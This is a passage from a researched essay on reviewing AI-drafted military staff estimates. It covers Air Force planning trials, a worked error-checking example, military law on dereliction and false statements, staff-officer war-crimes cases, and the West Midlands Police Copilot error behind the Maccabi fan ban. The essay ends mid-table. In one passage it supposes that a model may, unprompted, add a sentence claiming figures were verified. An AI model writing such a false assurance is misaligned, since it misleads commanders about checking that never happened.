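In the third trial, in September 2025, American, Canadian and British operators typically took about 19 minutes to generate courses of action, and 48 per cent of these were "viable and tactically valid". The best tool took under a minute and scored 97 per cent, according to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an Air Force account. The Air Force judged the plans itself. Its account does not name the judges, explain how they scored a plan or say whether they knew which plans came from a machine. It also omits the other tools' scores.

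Colonel John Ohlund, who led the work, added several caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the operators' normal training, put the operators under stress and gave them an hour. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Both sides received about twenty pages of briefing documents, but the company behind the best tool had standardised the data and adjusted the spreadsheets so its software could read them. None of the tools was ready for operational use.

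The third trial also can't show whether the tools had stopped making mistakes about cloud. Henley explains that the simulation did not fully include weather and that people added its effects by hand, for example by closing an airfield.

The people who would have to approve a machine's plan produced a workable one of their own only 48 per cent of the time, which may be the more worrying figure for a reviewing officer. Judging a plan is often easier than making one, and a lieutenant in the trial did recognise some of the machine's plans as "about 80% solutions". But an operator who doesn't know how a jammer works will struggle to spot a plan that misuses one. The published results score only the plans, so they don't show how many of the bad machine plans an operator would have approved. Henley (2026) reports that the Air Force was still running these trials in September 2026, so it could measure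 this.

### How long it takes to check twenty pages

The figures in this example are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Suppose a model writes a twenty-page estimate containing 120 claims that an officer could check, such as a fuel figure, a distance or a unit's location. If 3 per cent are wrong, the draft contains 3.6 errors on average. A reviewer who checks every claim and catches 70 per cent of the errors misses about one on average (3.6 × 0.3). If the errors are independent, there is roughly a two-in-three chance that at least one gets through.

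If an officer spends two minutes checking each claim, the review takes four hours. The brigade at Fort Polk took about 23 hours to produce each of its orders, so one officer would spend about a sixth of that time checking one document.

| Change to the example | Errors in the draft | Errors left after review | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | 1.1 | 4 hours |
| The estimate is three pages long | 0.5 | 0.2 | 36 minutes |
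| The model gets only 1% of claims wrong | 1.2 | 0.4 | 4 hours |
| The reviewer barely knows the subject and catches 20% | 3.6 | 2.9 | 4 hours |
| The reviewer has twenty minutes and checks ten claims at random | 3.6 | 3.4 | 20 minutes |

A reviewer who doesn't know the subject can spend the whole four hours and still miss most of the errors. Length matters almost as much as knowledge of the subject. Weist's summaries grew from three pages to twenty, and if they were equally dense, they would have taken nearly seven times as long to check. A commander who wants estimates that staff can verify might do more good by limiting their length than by issuing another instruction to verify.

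The major with twenty minutes does have a better option than checking ten claims at random. The choice between the northern and southern routes depends on nine claims:

- the fuel that each of the three battalions holds
- how much the brigade burns in a day
- how many days each of the two routes takes
- how much fuel the convoy carries
- when the convoy reaches the southern route
- that no convoy can reach the northern route

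Checking all nine takes 18 minutes. At the same error rate, the chance that at least one is wrong falls from about 24 per cent to about 8. The estimate as a whole still contains about 3.4 errors, the same as after the random check, but far fewer of them could send the brigade up the wrong road.

The major can find the claims that matter by asking how wrong each figure would have to be to change the recommendation. The brigade has 48,000 gallons on paper and needs 40,000 for the northern route, so overstating any battalion's holding by more than 8,000 gallons would reverse the advice. So would daily consumption above 24,000 gallons instead of 20,000. A wrong grid reference for the brigade's workshop would not. The reviewer has to understand the calculation to work this out, which is another reason an S4 who has done the subtraction makes a better reviewer.

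This shortcut has limits. A running estimate serves several sections, and a figure that does not affect the fuel decision may be the one the medical staff use to place their ambulances. A count of the draft's claims also would not include anything the model left out, such as the flooding on the southern road.

Errors may also come in clusters. If the model read yesterday's reports by mistake, all three fuel figures could be wrong. This would help the reviewer catch them, because one wrong figure is a good reason to distrust the other two. After finding one mistake, the reviewer would therefore do better to go back to the original reports than to correct it and read on.

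An ordinary program can check the figures in an estimate against the battalions' reports in seconds and flag any that differ. If half of the 120 claims are figures of this kind, the major has 60 left to check and needs two hours. The program would have caught the 21,000 if it had been given the second battalion's original report.

### Human errors and better models

People who defend machine drafting can fairly point out that humans make errors too. A lieutenant copying numbers at three in the morning also swaps digits, and in the Air Force's third trial the people did much worse than the best machine. Human reports can also be wrong on purpose. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, recalls that American units in Vietnam exaggerated enemy casualties to please their superiors, who used the body count to measure progress. He cites a study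 which found that only 2 per cent of American commanders thought the body count was an effective measure.

A reviewer who compared an estimate with those reports would have found that every figure matched. A model can't earn a promotion by inflating the count, but it would have copied the inflated number just as a clerk would. Checking a draft against its sources finds errors made during drafting. To catch false reports, the commander needs someone who knows the unit well enough to doubt what it sends.

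The case for machine drafting depends on what headquarters do with the time it saves. If a model saves a section six hours of drafting and the section uses four of them for checking, the estimate may be more accurate than before and still arrive sooner. If the commander instead makes the deadline six hours earlier, nobody has time to check it.

Newer models probably make fewer errors than GPT-4o, which the War College team used in its war game, but it is harder to say how many fewer a current model would make in a fuel estimate. The nearest thing to a measurement is the 97 per cent from the Air Force's trial, but that figure comes from specialised software working on data that the software's makers had tidied up.

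Reviewers may also become more likely to miss a model's errors as the model improves. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. The same could plausibly happen to a major who has checked fifty estimates and found no errors.

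On the illustrative figures, a new model that cuts the error rate from 3 per cent to 2 brings no gain if the reviewer's catch rate falls from 70 per cent to 55. If the model cuts the error rate to 1 per cent, the colonel is worse off only if the catch rate falls below 10 per cent. A large improvement in the model is therefore probably worth having even if officers grow careless, but a small one may not be.

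Airport security has a similar problem, since screeners hardly ever see a real bomb. Some airports insert false images of weapons into the X-ray pictures to keep screeners alert and to record how many they find. A headquarters could do the same by planting a few wrong figures in a draft before the major reviews it. Someone would have to keep a list of the planted errors and take out any the major missed before the estimate reached the colonel, but the brigade would then know what share of planted errors its reviewers catch.

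## When a staff officer can be punished for a wrong estimate

A staff officer who briefs a false figure has to answer for it, but a court can't convict the officer just because the figure was false. US military law makes it a crime to neglect a duty or to lie in an official statement. Whether a wrong estimate leads to either charge depends mostly on what the officer did before forwarding it and what the officer wrote about that work.

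The rules are in the Manual for Courts-Martial, which the president issues for all the US armed forces. *Current Publications*, from the Joint Service Committee on Military Justice, lists the 2024 edition as the latest. The committee reviews the manual every year and put further changes out for public comment in late 2025, but a copy of its *Changes Since 2012 MCM* made at the end of August 2026 shows no amending order after December 2024. Neither offence mentions AI, so prosecutors would have to apply rules meant for paper documents written by people.

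### Dereliction of duty

The likeliest charge over a wrong estimate is dereliction, under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice. The Joint Service Committee on Military Justice's *Punitive Articles*, the part of the manual that defines the offences, lists what the prosecution must prove:

- the officer had a certain duty
- the officer knew of the duty, or reasonably should have known of it
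- the officer failed in it wilfully, or through neglect or culpable inefficiency

If the failure killed or gravely injured someone else, the prosecution can prove that as well, and the maximum sentence rises.

A duty can come from a regulation, an order, a unit's standing procedures or the custom of the service. The last two matter here because ignoring the Army's 2024 memo on generative AI is probably not an offence in itself. The memo says only that users "should" verify outputs, and regulations that merely give guidelines or advice may not be enforceable as general orders. A general order also has to come from the president, a secretary or a senior commander. The Army's chief information officer issued the memo, so it meets that requirement only if he was acting for the Secretary of the Army.

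A prosecutor can charge dereliction even if the memo is not an order, because manuals, training and testimony from people who held similar posts can also show that an officer should have known of a duty. For example, a former S4 could testify that logistics officers were comparing supply figures with reports long before language models existed.

In *United States v. Blanks* (2018), the Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, the highest US military court, confirmed that negligence is enough to convict someone of dereliction of duty. Negligence means taking less care than a reasonably prudent person would have taken "under the same or similar circumstances". Those circumstances include the time available, so a major with twenty minutes to check a twenty-page draft is probably not negligent for leaving most of it unchecked. It is harder to excuse a major who lets the colonel believe that someone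 had checked the draft.

A defence lawyer might cite the puzzle experiments in which people who consulted a chatbot followed its wrong answers about 80 per cent of the time. That may not help the major much, because the law compares the major with a prudent person, and most people may fall short of that standard.

Wilful dereliction requires intent. An officer who forgets to open the movement table is negligent at worst, but one who knows the job includes opening it and decides not to may have been wilfully derelict. Culpable inefficiency covers slack work with no reasonable or just excuse.

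Ineptitude is not an offence, so a court can't convict an officer of dereliction if he or she tries honestly and fails for lack of ability. The manual's example is a recruit who works hard throughout rifle training and still can't hit enough targets to qualify. In *United States v. Kelchner* (1966), a military appeals court made the same distinction when it examined a charge of negligently failing to supervise "adequately". The court explained that negligence concerns how carefully a person acted, whereas a result can be inadequate because the person was inept.

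A false estimate is an inadequate result, so the prosecution has to find the careless act behind it. The manual's sample charge has a blank for what the accused failed to do, and "failed to compare the travel time with the movement table" would fill it much better than "failed to produce a correct estimate."

Such an omission can be a clerical slip that any staff section could make, as one of the charges in the Court of Military Appeals' *United States v. Lawson* (1993) shows. During a night exercise in 1988, a Marine lieutenant posted Lance Corporal Jason Rother alone in the desert as a road guide. Nobody collected him, and he died of exposure. Prosecutors charged the lieutenant with failing to post Rother with a partner, failing to post him on the main route, and failing to get a list of the men he was posting.

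The ineptitude rule also applies to machine-drafted work. An artillery officer filling in as a logistics officer may read every line of a model's estimate and still not know that a convoy can't average 60 kilometres an hour on a mountain track. If he did his honest best, he has committed no offence. Whoever gave him the job and the tool, but nobody to ask, is more answerable for the error.

The maximum penalties for dereliction are low unless somebody is hurt:

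| Offence | Longest confinement | Discharge |
|---|---|---|
| Negligent dereliction | 3 months | None |
| Negligent dereliction causing death or grievous injury | 18 months | Bad-conduct |
| Wilful dereliction | 6 months | Bad-conduct |
| Wilful dereliction causing death or grievous injury | 2 years | Dishonourable |
| False official statement | 5 years | Dishonourable |

Joseph L. Jordan's *UCMJ Article 92*, a defence firm's guide, cites the same maximums for negligent dereliction from the 2024 edition. The discharges in the table apply to enlisted people. A general court-martial can dismiss a commissioned officer it convicts of any offence, so even the three-month offence could end a major's career.

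The sentence an officer faces depends heavily on luck. An officer who carelessly forwards a false travel time faces three months if the convoy is merely late, but eighteen months if soldiers die as a result. For the longer sentence, the prosecution would have to prove that the carelessness caused the deaths, which is hard when an enemy fired the shots.

The law is tougher on sailors and aircrew. Under Article 110 in the Joint Service Committee on Military Justice's *Manual for Courts-Martial United States* (2023), an officer who negligently endangers a ship or aircraft can be confined for up to two years, even if nobody is hurt. One of its sample charges is failing to keep an accurate "running plot" of a vessel's true position, which is about as close as the manual comes to a running estimate. Article 110 also states that a mere error of judgement that a reasonably able person might have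 made is not an offence. Article 92 doesn't state this, but its test of a reasonably prudent person should usually lead to the same result.

### False official statements

Under Article 107, which covers lies, the prosecution must prove that the officer signed an official document or made an official statement, that it was false in some respect, that the officer knew it was false at the time, and that the officer meant to deceive. The Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces has listed the same four elements.

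An officer can commit the offence in a spoken briefing as well as in writing. The false statement need not be about anything important, though if it is, that is better evidence of intent to deceive. An honest but mistaken belief that the statement was true is a defence.

That defence covers most machine-drafted errors. If the major believed that the second battalion had 21,000 gallons, telling the colonel so was not an offence under Article 107, however foolish the belief. Joseph L. Jordan's *UCMJ Article 107* argues that neither carelessness nor recklessness is enough for a conviction. Jordan's firm is a defence firm and has an interest in reading Article 107 narrowly, but the article's wording supports that reading.

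Service members could easily get a different impression from *Generative AI at the DoW*, an article by Tully Legal, a law firm that represents them. It warns that when a model hallucinates, "any resulting false official statements are your responsibility", and that anyone who signs a document containing false information is liable. The article doesn't mention knowledge or intent. The firm is right that the person, not the program, would face any charge, but signing a document that contains a hallucinated number doesn't prove that the signer lied.

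Prosecutors can answer a claim of ignorance by arguing that the officer deliberately avoided the fact, which military courts have sometimes treated as equivalent to knowing it. An officer who suspected that a travel time was wrong and avoided checking the movement table so as not to find out could be treated as having known, but one who was just too lazy to read the draft probably wouldn't be.

An officer can also be punished for a lie he or she uses a model to write. An older text of Article 77 from the Joint Service Committee on Military Justice treats a person as the perpetrator if he or she knowingly brings about an offence through an "inanimate agency or instrumentality". Suppose an S4 who favours the northern route tells a model to shorten the travel time until the route looks feasible, then sends the result to the colonel. The S4 has made a false official statement, just as if he or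 she had typed the number. If a lieutenant gave the model that instruction and the major forwarded the draft in good faith, the lieutenant is the one who lied.

British law is broader in some ways. Under the Armed Forces Act 2006, performing any duty negligently without reasonable excuse carries up to two years in prison, whether or not anyone is hurt. The Act also makes it an offence to make an official record knowing that it is false in a material respect, and it treats someone who adopts a record made by "another person" as having made it. Lawyers could dispute whether that wording covers a model's draft. Even if it does, the officer commits the offence only if he or she knows the record is false.

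### Three majors and one travel time

Suppose a model drafts a supply estimate in which an ammunition convoy takes four hours to reach the brigade, but the transport company's movement table gives seven. The colonel times an attack using the four-hour figure, and the infantry have to stop halfway because they are short of ammunition. Nobody is hurt. Consider three majors who might have forwarded that draft.

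Major Adams compared the draft with the movement table. She checked the distance, the start time and the number of trucks, but read the travel time from the line for a different road, where it happened to be four hours. She forwarded the estimate believing it was right.

Major Brooks never opened the draft. He sent it to the colonel with the words "Supply estimate attached."

Major Cole never opened it either. He wrote, "Supply estimate attached. I have verified all times and distances."

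Adams has probably committed no offence. She knew her duty and tried to do it, and a prudent officer can misread a line in a table. A prosecutor might argue that she should have noticed the line was for the wrong road, but would have to show that her check was careless, not just unsuccessful. She could have written "verified" without breaking Article 107, because she honestly believed it.

Brooks could be charged with dereliction. He had a duty to check the estimate, by custom and under whatever rules his service has for AI output, and he didn't. If he forgot, the charge is neglect. If he knew he had to read the draft and chose not to, the prosecution could allege wilful dereliction, although the defence would reply that he never intended the colonel to get a wrong answer. Article 107 doesn't apply, because he didn't know the travel time was false and didn't claim to have checked it.

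Cole has the same problem as Brooks and a much more serious one. He didn't know the travel time was wrong, but he knew he hadn't verified it, so he knew his sentence about verification was false. The obvious reason for writing it was to make the colonel trust the estimate. He would have committed the same offence even if the convoy had taken four hours, because he lied about his own work.

| | Adams checked and missed it | Brooks did not read it | Cole did not read it and wrote "verified" |
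|---|---|---|---|
| Dereliction | Unlikely | Likely through neglect, possibly wilful | Likely through neglect, possibly wilful |
| False official statement | No | No | Yes, if the prosecution proves he meant to deceive |
| Longest confinement | None | 3 months, or 6 if wilful | 5 years for the statement, plus any for dereliction |
| Reprimand, poor evaluation or relief | Possible | Likely | Very likely |

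Cole's case is also the easiest to prove. To convict Brooks of wilful dereliction, the prosecution must prove why he didn't read the draft, and he may be the only person who knows. Cole put his false claim in writing. If the Army's stored prompts and outputs show that the model finished a twenty-page estimate forty seconds before Cole's email, he will have difficulty explaining how he verified every time and distance in it.

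Cole would have a defence to the more serious charge if the model wrote the sentence saying the figures had been verified and he forwarded the draft without reading it. He wouldn't have known the claim was there, so he would be in the same position as Brooks. A model may well add such a sentence unprompted, because finished staff papers often say that someone has verified the figures.

The difference between Brooks and Cole makes sense from the colonel's side, although it seems perverse. Cole's assurance removed the colonel's reason to ask about checking, which the colonel might have done if told nothing. But an officer who knows the law may conclude that the safest course is never to write "verified". The colonel would then know less about every estimate, including those that somebody did check.

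Acting under orders is also a defence to any offence, unless the person knew the order was unlawful or a person of ordinary sense would have known. The Orders Project's *A Sourcebook for Advising Military Personnel* (2025), a guide for lawyers, reproduces this rule from the 2024 manual. If the colonel had told Brooks to forward the model's draft immediately without reading it, Brooks could rely on that order. An order to write that he had verified something he hadn't read would not protect Cole, because anyone of ordinary sense would recognise it as an order to lie.

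### Reprimands, evaluations and relief

Few wrong estimates would reach a court-martial, where the prosecution must prove its case beyond reasonable doubt. A commander has quicker ways to act against a staff officer, and they require much less proof.

In the US Army, the usual first step is an administrative investigation under Army Regulation 15-6. An investigating officer takes statements, collects the documents and makes findings by a preponderance of the evidence, which means each finding must be more likely true than not. If it is 60 per cent likely that Brooks never opened the draft, the investigating officer can find that he didn't, but a court-martial should not convict him on that evidence.

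A general may then reprimand the major in writing and, after considering the major's reply, place the reprimand in the major's permanent file, where promotion boards will see it. An officer who later asks the Army to remove a reprimand has to show by clear and convincing evidence that it is untrue or unjust, which is a higher standard than the investigation had to meet.

An evaluation requires even less, because the major's superiors don't have to establish any fault. They write a report at least once a year and can describe the major as one of the weaker officers they have worked with, which in a competitive rank may be enough to prevent another promotion. A commander can also relieve a staff officer who has shown poor judgement or can't do the job, and the officer then gets a special report recording the relief. In bad enough cases, the Army can hold a board to decide whether to discharge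 the officer, again on a preponderance of the evidence.

Nonjudicial punishment falls between these measures and a trial in severity. Under Article 15, a commander can punish a minor offence by, for example, taking part of the offender's pay. The Army tells its commanders to be convinced of guilt beyond reasonable doubt before punishing someone this way, while the Navy and Marine Corps require only a preponderance of the evidence. Most service members can refuse nonjudicial punishment and demand a court-martial.

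Adams is not criminally liable but could still receive a poor evaluation or be relieved. The manual forbids punishing an officer for ineptitude, but neither measure is legally a punishment. The colonel could decide that an officer who misreads movement tables should not run a logistics section, and Adams could say little in reply except that the mistake was honest.

This supports the forwarding view in one respect, because an army can hold the major to account for a wrong estimate without proving a crime. It is also a weakness, because the people who decide how careless the major was may include the colonel who left twenty minutes for the review, and a low standard of proof makes it easier for them to blame the most junior person who signed anything. An investigating officer can also recommend action against the colonel, but only if the general who ordered the investigation has asked about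 more than the major.

### Staff officers on trial for war crimes

Courts have seldom tried staff officers over the documents they prepared. The best-known cases concern criminal orders rather than wrong figures, so they don't show what would happen to Adams or Brooks. But they do address when an officer without command becomes guilty through a document that takes effect on someone else's authority, a question that machine drafting raises again.

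An American tribunal at Nuremberg gave the fullest answer in October 1948, in the High Command trial of senior German officers. Some defendants had never commanded the troops who carried out the killings. Rudolf Lehmann, the head of the armed forces' legal department, had helped draft a May 1941 order that denied Soviet civilians the protection of military courts and ended the duty to prosecute German soldiers for crimes against them. Walter Warlimont, the deputy chief of the operations staff, had signed the letter that distributed the order to kill captured Soviet political officers.

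The tribunal rejected the view that such men had only done paperwork. An army can't carry out an idea until its staff turns it into a proper order. The tribunal held that if the idea is criminal, a staff officer commits a crime if he "puts that idea into the form of a military order", either himself or through subordinates, or if he personally sees to its distribution. Lehmann received seven years and Warlimont received life, which the American authorities later reduced to eighteen years.

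The judges also held that a chief of staff who takes no part in criminal orders or in carrying them out isn't guilty of crimes that the command's troops commit, even though he works beside the commander. He can't order the troops to stop and can only raise the matter with his commander.

Similar reasoning had helped General Hermann Foertsch eight months earlier, in the Hostages trial. He had been chief of staff to a succession of German commanders in the Balkans while their troops shot thousands of hostages in reprisals. The tribunal had no doubt that he knew about the shootings. It acquitted him because he had no command authority, had tried to get some of the unlawful orders withdrawn or softened, and had not been shown to have taken part through any responsible act of his own.

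Still, reprisal orders and reports had gone through Foertsch's headquarters, and the High Command judges might not have acquitted him. The tribunals agreed that knowledge alone is not enough to convict a staff officer, and that a lack of command doesn't protect one who takes part. They seem to have differed over how much handling of an order counts as taking part.

The case of Radivoje Miletić, at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, is closer to modern staff work. Miletić was head of operations on the main staff of the Bosnian Serb army. In March 1995 the Bosnian Serb president, Radovan Karadžić, signed Directive 7, which names Miletić as its drafter. Most of the directive reads like a normal campaign plan, but one sentence is an order to the army to create an "unbearable situation of total insecurity" for the people of Srebrenica and Žepa, with no hope of survival.

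In June 2010, the judges in the Popović case convicted Miletić of crimes that included persecution and forcibly moving the Muslims of the two enclaves from their homes. They counted his drafting of the directive among his contributions to the plan, along with his part in restricting aid convoys and his work keeping the commanders informed. He had not signed the directive and had no authority to order anybody out of Srebrenica. They sentenced him to nineteen years, which the appeals judges reduced to eighteen in 2015.

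The convictions of Lehmann, Warlimont and Miletić all depended on their knowing what their documents were for. If a model had put that sentence into a forty-page directive and a colonel had sent it up unread, these judgments would be poor grounds for convicting him of a war crime, though a US court-martial might still convict him of dereliction. An officer who did read it could not defend himself by saying that the model wrote it, since the High Command judges did not excuse officers whose subordinates had done the drafting.

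### The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade

The mistaken American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade is a better guide for cases of carelessness. An American bomber hit the embassy on the night of 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, killing three Chinese journalists and injuring about twenty other people. The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms procurement agency a few hundred metres away.

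George Tenet, the director of the Central Intelligence Agency, explained the error to a congressional committee that July. His agency had proposed the target. Its officers had the right street address but no map showing where the building stood, so they estimated its position from building numbers on nearby streets. This was a field navigation technique for finding an approximate location, and Tenet said nobody should have used it to aim bombs.

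The later checks failed too. The military's databases for protecting embassies still listed the Chinese embassy at its old address, though it had moved in 1996, so reviewers who checked the proposed target against them found no conflict. An intelligence officer doubted that the building was the right one and told others before the attack, but it went ahead.

The reviewers faced a problem much like that of checking a machine-drafted estimate against a bad source. The location looked precise, and every record they consulted agreed with it. Each reviewer could also assume that an earlier one had identified the building.

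In April 2000 the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others, some of them managers. According to press accounts, the dismissed man had worked out the location. The agency also praised an employee who had questioned the target. No one was prosecuted. China had demanded punishment for those responsible and has never accepted that the bombing was an accident.

CIA employees are civilians, so they could not be charged with dereliction under Article 92, and one agency's decision sets no precedent for an army. But the result fits the American military rules fairly well. Nobody had knowingly given a false location, so the agency treated the error as bad work and dealt with it administratively, even though people had died. It also punished people above the man who made the mistake, as the institutional view would recommend. No language model was involved, but the officer lost his job even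 though the agency could have blamed a faulty method and out-of-date databases.

### No known case over AI-drafted work

There appears to be no public case of any armed force disciplining an officer over staff work that a language model drafted. Tully Legal's warning, for instance, uses an invented example in which an executive officer puts classified information into GenAI.mil while preparing a weekly report. The clearest offence in that example is the leak, not an error by the model.

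The absence of a known case is weak evidence that no officer has been punished over a model's error. GenAI.mil opened only in December 2025, and an investigation followed by a court-martial can easily take a year or more. Armies also don't normally publish reprimands or evaluations, so a major could already have lost a job over a wrong travel time from a model without anyone outside the brigade hearing of it. Unless the paperwork mentions the model, even the army may not be able to count such cases later.

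No military case is public yet, so the best record of what happens to people who pass on a model's mistake comes from a British police force, where a misconduct inquiry followed such a mistake.

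## What happened when an AI error reached decision-makers in the West Midlands

On 6 November 2025 the Birmingham football club Aston Villa played the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv with no Maccabi supporters in the ground. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel that Birmingham City Council convenes, had decided three weeks earlier to keep them out, on the advice of West Midlands Police. In a written report to the group, the police said Maccabi's most recent match in Britain had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023. That match never took place and was an error generated by Microsoft Copilot, an assistant built on language models.

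This is the closest known case to a wrong staff estimate, because the police assessed a situation and recommended what to do, and a separate body relied on their work to decide. British police run large operations under a gold commander, who sets the strategy, a silver commander, who plans the tactics, and bronze commanders, who each run one part. Here the silver commander did roughly what the major does with the fuel estimate, and the advisory group was in the colonel's position.

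### From an online search to the advisory group

Craig Guildford, then the chief constable, told MPs on the Home Affairs Committee, which oversees the Home Office, that an officer had first looked for Maccabi's earlier matches in the intelligence system that football officers across the country use (*Oral evidence*, 2026). The officer found nothing there and looked online instead. At the same hearing Mark Roberts, the national lead for football policing, explained that Maccabi had played in Britain but that the system held no recorded incidents. Paul Kohler, one of the MPs, suggested that the lack of recorded incidents was the answer. The officer would have had nothing false to report if the search had ended there.

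Assistant Chief Constable Mike O'Hara, who became gold commander on 17 October, said the first gold meeting had heard about this online research "very early on". That meeting was apparently on 17 September. If the West Ham match was mentioned there, it had circulated for about five weeks before the advisory group saw it.

At that point the force was planning to admit Maccabi's supporters. It changed its plan after 1 October, when the chief inspector in charge of its football unit spoke online with three Dutch police commanders. They had policed Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024, when some Maccabi supporters caused disorder and local people then attacked Maccabi supporters. Nobody recorded the call. The chief inspector took notes by hand, turned them into an email he sent on 9 October, and disposed of the notes.

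Sir Andy Cooke (2026) described the events in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, which gave the preliminary views he sent to the Home Secretary on 14 January 2026. As chief inspector of constabulary, he examined how well police forces work. He found nothing materially wrong with the silver commander's spoken briefing to the advisory group on 7 October, apart from one detail that a colleague added. The group's chair then asked for a clearer rationale, and the gold commander at the time replied on 10 October with a letter that contained inaccurate statements about Amsterdam. On 16 October the group decided that Maccabi should get no tickets.

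After heavy public criticism, the chair asked the police to put their case in writing for another meeting on 24 October. The silver commander prepared the report, which repeated inaccurate statements from the letter and added others, including one about the West Ham match. Someone at "the most senior level of the force" approved it. The bronze commander for intelligence, whose job was to collate and assess this kind of material, did not help prepare the report, and some of its contents had never passed through the force's intelligence structure.

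It is harder to say who made the decision. Simon Foster, the elected commissioner who oversees the force, said it was "not a decision of West Midlands Police". According to the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), published on 22 February, responsibility ultimately lay with the city council, which issues the ground's safety certificate, but the police were the main influence on the decision. Cooke thought the police had argued so strongly that the group had little or no choice. A colonel who approves a recommendation with one word may have as little choice in practice, but can't say afterwards that the decision was someone else's.

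### Eight inaccuracies, at least one of them from Copilot

Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in the written report and did not claim that his list was complete.

| What the police wrote | What Cooke found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi played West Ham in November 2023 | There was no such match |
| The Dutch deployed 5,000 officers | The Dutch commanders said 1,200 |
| Over 200 of the travelling fans had links to the Israeli military | The police had merged several sources and stated the result as fact |
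| 500 to 600 fans targeted Muslim communities | Fans had targeted individuals, not residential communities |
| These fans tore down Palestinian flags | Dutch police knew of one flag, and official reports recorded three incidents involving flags |
| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | There was one report of an assault on one driver, and damage to other vehicles |
| They threw members of the public into the river | Someone had thrown a Maccabi supporter into a canal |
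| Several Dutch officers were injured | One officer had lost some hearing |

Cooke attributed only the West Ham match to Copilot. One of his interviewees told him that it came from a Copilot search and called it "an AI hallucination". The Home Affairs Committee, reporting more than five weeks later, had seen confidential evidence that some of the key claims about Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query. It also said that an AI search had supplied some of the questionable material in the letter of 10 October, but did not specify which claims. On the published evidence, Copilot was the source of at least one of the eight inaccuracies, and perhaps of several. If the MPs are right about the letter, false AI output may have reached the group's chair six days before the ban, while the West Ham match arrived a week after it.

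People made some of the other errors without AI. Guildford said the figure of 5,000 officers was his silver commander's "professional assumption" about a deployment over several days, and nobody checked it with Amsterdam. The Dutch commanders recalled telling the force that Paris had used 5,000 officers for a match involving Israel's national team, so somebody may also have mistakenly attributed the Paris figure to Amsterdam. The river claim could have come from Copilot, a misunderstanding on the call or a careless reading of the Dutch reports. The chief inspector's handwritten notes might have helped to identify the source, as would a stored copy of the Copilot query, which the US Army's rules would have required.

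Guildford told MPs that the West Ham error had "no material impact" on the report. That was reasonable, since the police had not alleged any trouble at the nonexistent match and their argument did not depend on it. The river claim mattered far more, because it blamed Maccabi supporters for an attack in which a Maccabi supporter was the victim.

But the claim about the West Ham match was by far the easiest of the eight to check. Lord Mann, the government's adviser on antisemitism, told the committee that West Ham had played the Greek club Olympiacos that day, according to the UK Parliament transcript. He also said that if the match had been real, he would have expected the force to ask London's police how Maccabi's supporters had behaved there. One telephone call would have exposed the mistake. A major who had twenty minutes and checked only the facts on which a recommendation depends would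 sensibly have skipped the West Ham line, and would have missed the clearest available sign that nobody had checked the report.

### Three explanations to Parliament

MPs waited six weeks for a correct account of where the match had come from. On 1 December 2025 Guildford admitted that the reference was wrong and blamed "social media scraping". When Kohler suggested that someone had done an AI search, Guildford replied, "No, not at all." On 6 January he told the committee that the force had now traced the error to an officer who had googled the fixture, and said, "We do not use AI". O'Hara gave the same assurance. On 12 January Guildford wrote to the committee that the match had come from Copilot. He apologised and said he had learned this while the force was responding to the inspectorate.

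The committee concluded that he had not intentionally misled it. Further evidence from the force suggested that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that nobody had initially told him or O'Hara about it. But others in the force knew by 6 January, and the committee thought his failure to find out after a direct question in December showed "a remarkable lack of professional curiosity". American military law also treats lying and neglect as separate offences.

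The late disclosure also affects how to explain the original error. Automation bias may explain why the person who ran the search believed Copilot. It is a poor explanation for why anyone further up believed the result if they did not know a machine was involved, because they would have been trusting a colleague's research. A major who receives a polished page from a captain is in the same position unless somebody has labelled it as AI-drafted.

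### Confirmation bias and "basic due diligence"

Cooke's central finding was that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, had influenced both the police's recommendation and how strongly they presented it. His list of errors supports this. Apart from the West Ham match, every error made the disorder in Amsterdam look worse or Maccabi's supporters look more dangerous. Carelessness alone would probably have produced a few mistakes in the other direction.

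The force also gave too little weight to evidence of danger to the visitors. In early September it had received intelligence, which it rated as high-confidence, of calls among some local people to "arm themselves" before the match. The committee found that the police had played down this danger when they explained the ban. Both inquiries accepted that the match was high-risk, and neither found evidence that antisemitism had motivated the recommendation. Cooke saw no sign that political interference had influenced individual officers, but the MPs could not rule out that political pressure had played a part in the decision.

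The committee said the force "failed to do even basic due diligence" on the information it received, and the false AI material was one example. Without Copilot, the report would not have included the West Ham match, but it would still have included the figure of 5,000 officers.

Reviewers outside the force did little better. At Guildford's request, the national football policing unit reviewed the decision and supported it. Its review relied partly on information from West Midlands Police and is dated 21 October, before the police submitted the report containing the error, so it could not have caught that error. In December, Foster told MPs that he was satisfied with the chief constable's confidence in the intelligence, and at the same hearing he quoted at length from a Dutch report that contradicted that intelligence. The advisory group's chair asked for a clearer rationale a week before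 the decision. But the committee found that the group still accepted the recommendation on very little evidence and without challenging it enough, although much of what had happened in Amsterdam was on the public record.

### What happened to the people involved

Guildford retired on 16 January 2026. Two days earlier, the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, had said she had lost confidence in him (Jewish News, *Retired chief constable referred to police watchdog over Maccabi Tel Aviv fan*). He left with almost £60,000 (Wood, 2026, *Police chief who presided over Maccabi-Villa scandal walked away from job*).

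On 19 January the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), which investigates serious complaints against the police in England and Wales, opened its own investigation. The IOPC said the force had that day referred one senior officer and one staff member to it over the use of AI. The force also suspended Copilot. According to a Commons speech in Westminster Brief's *Maccabi Tel Aviv Fan Ban*, the force had been considering the use of AI at the time of the search but had not yet authorised it.

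On 26 August the IOPC (2026) announced that it had told five people they were under investigation. Three face allegations of gross misconduct, a breach serious enough to justify dismissal.

| Person | Most serious possible finding | Main allegation |
|---|---|---|
| Guildford | Gross misconduct | Failed to ensure due diligence and close scrutiny of the report |
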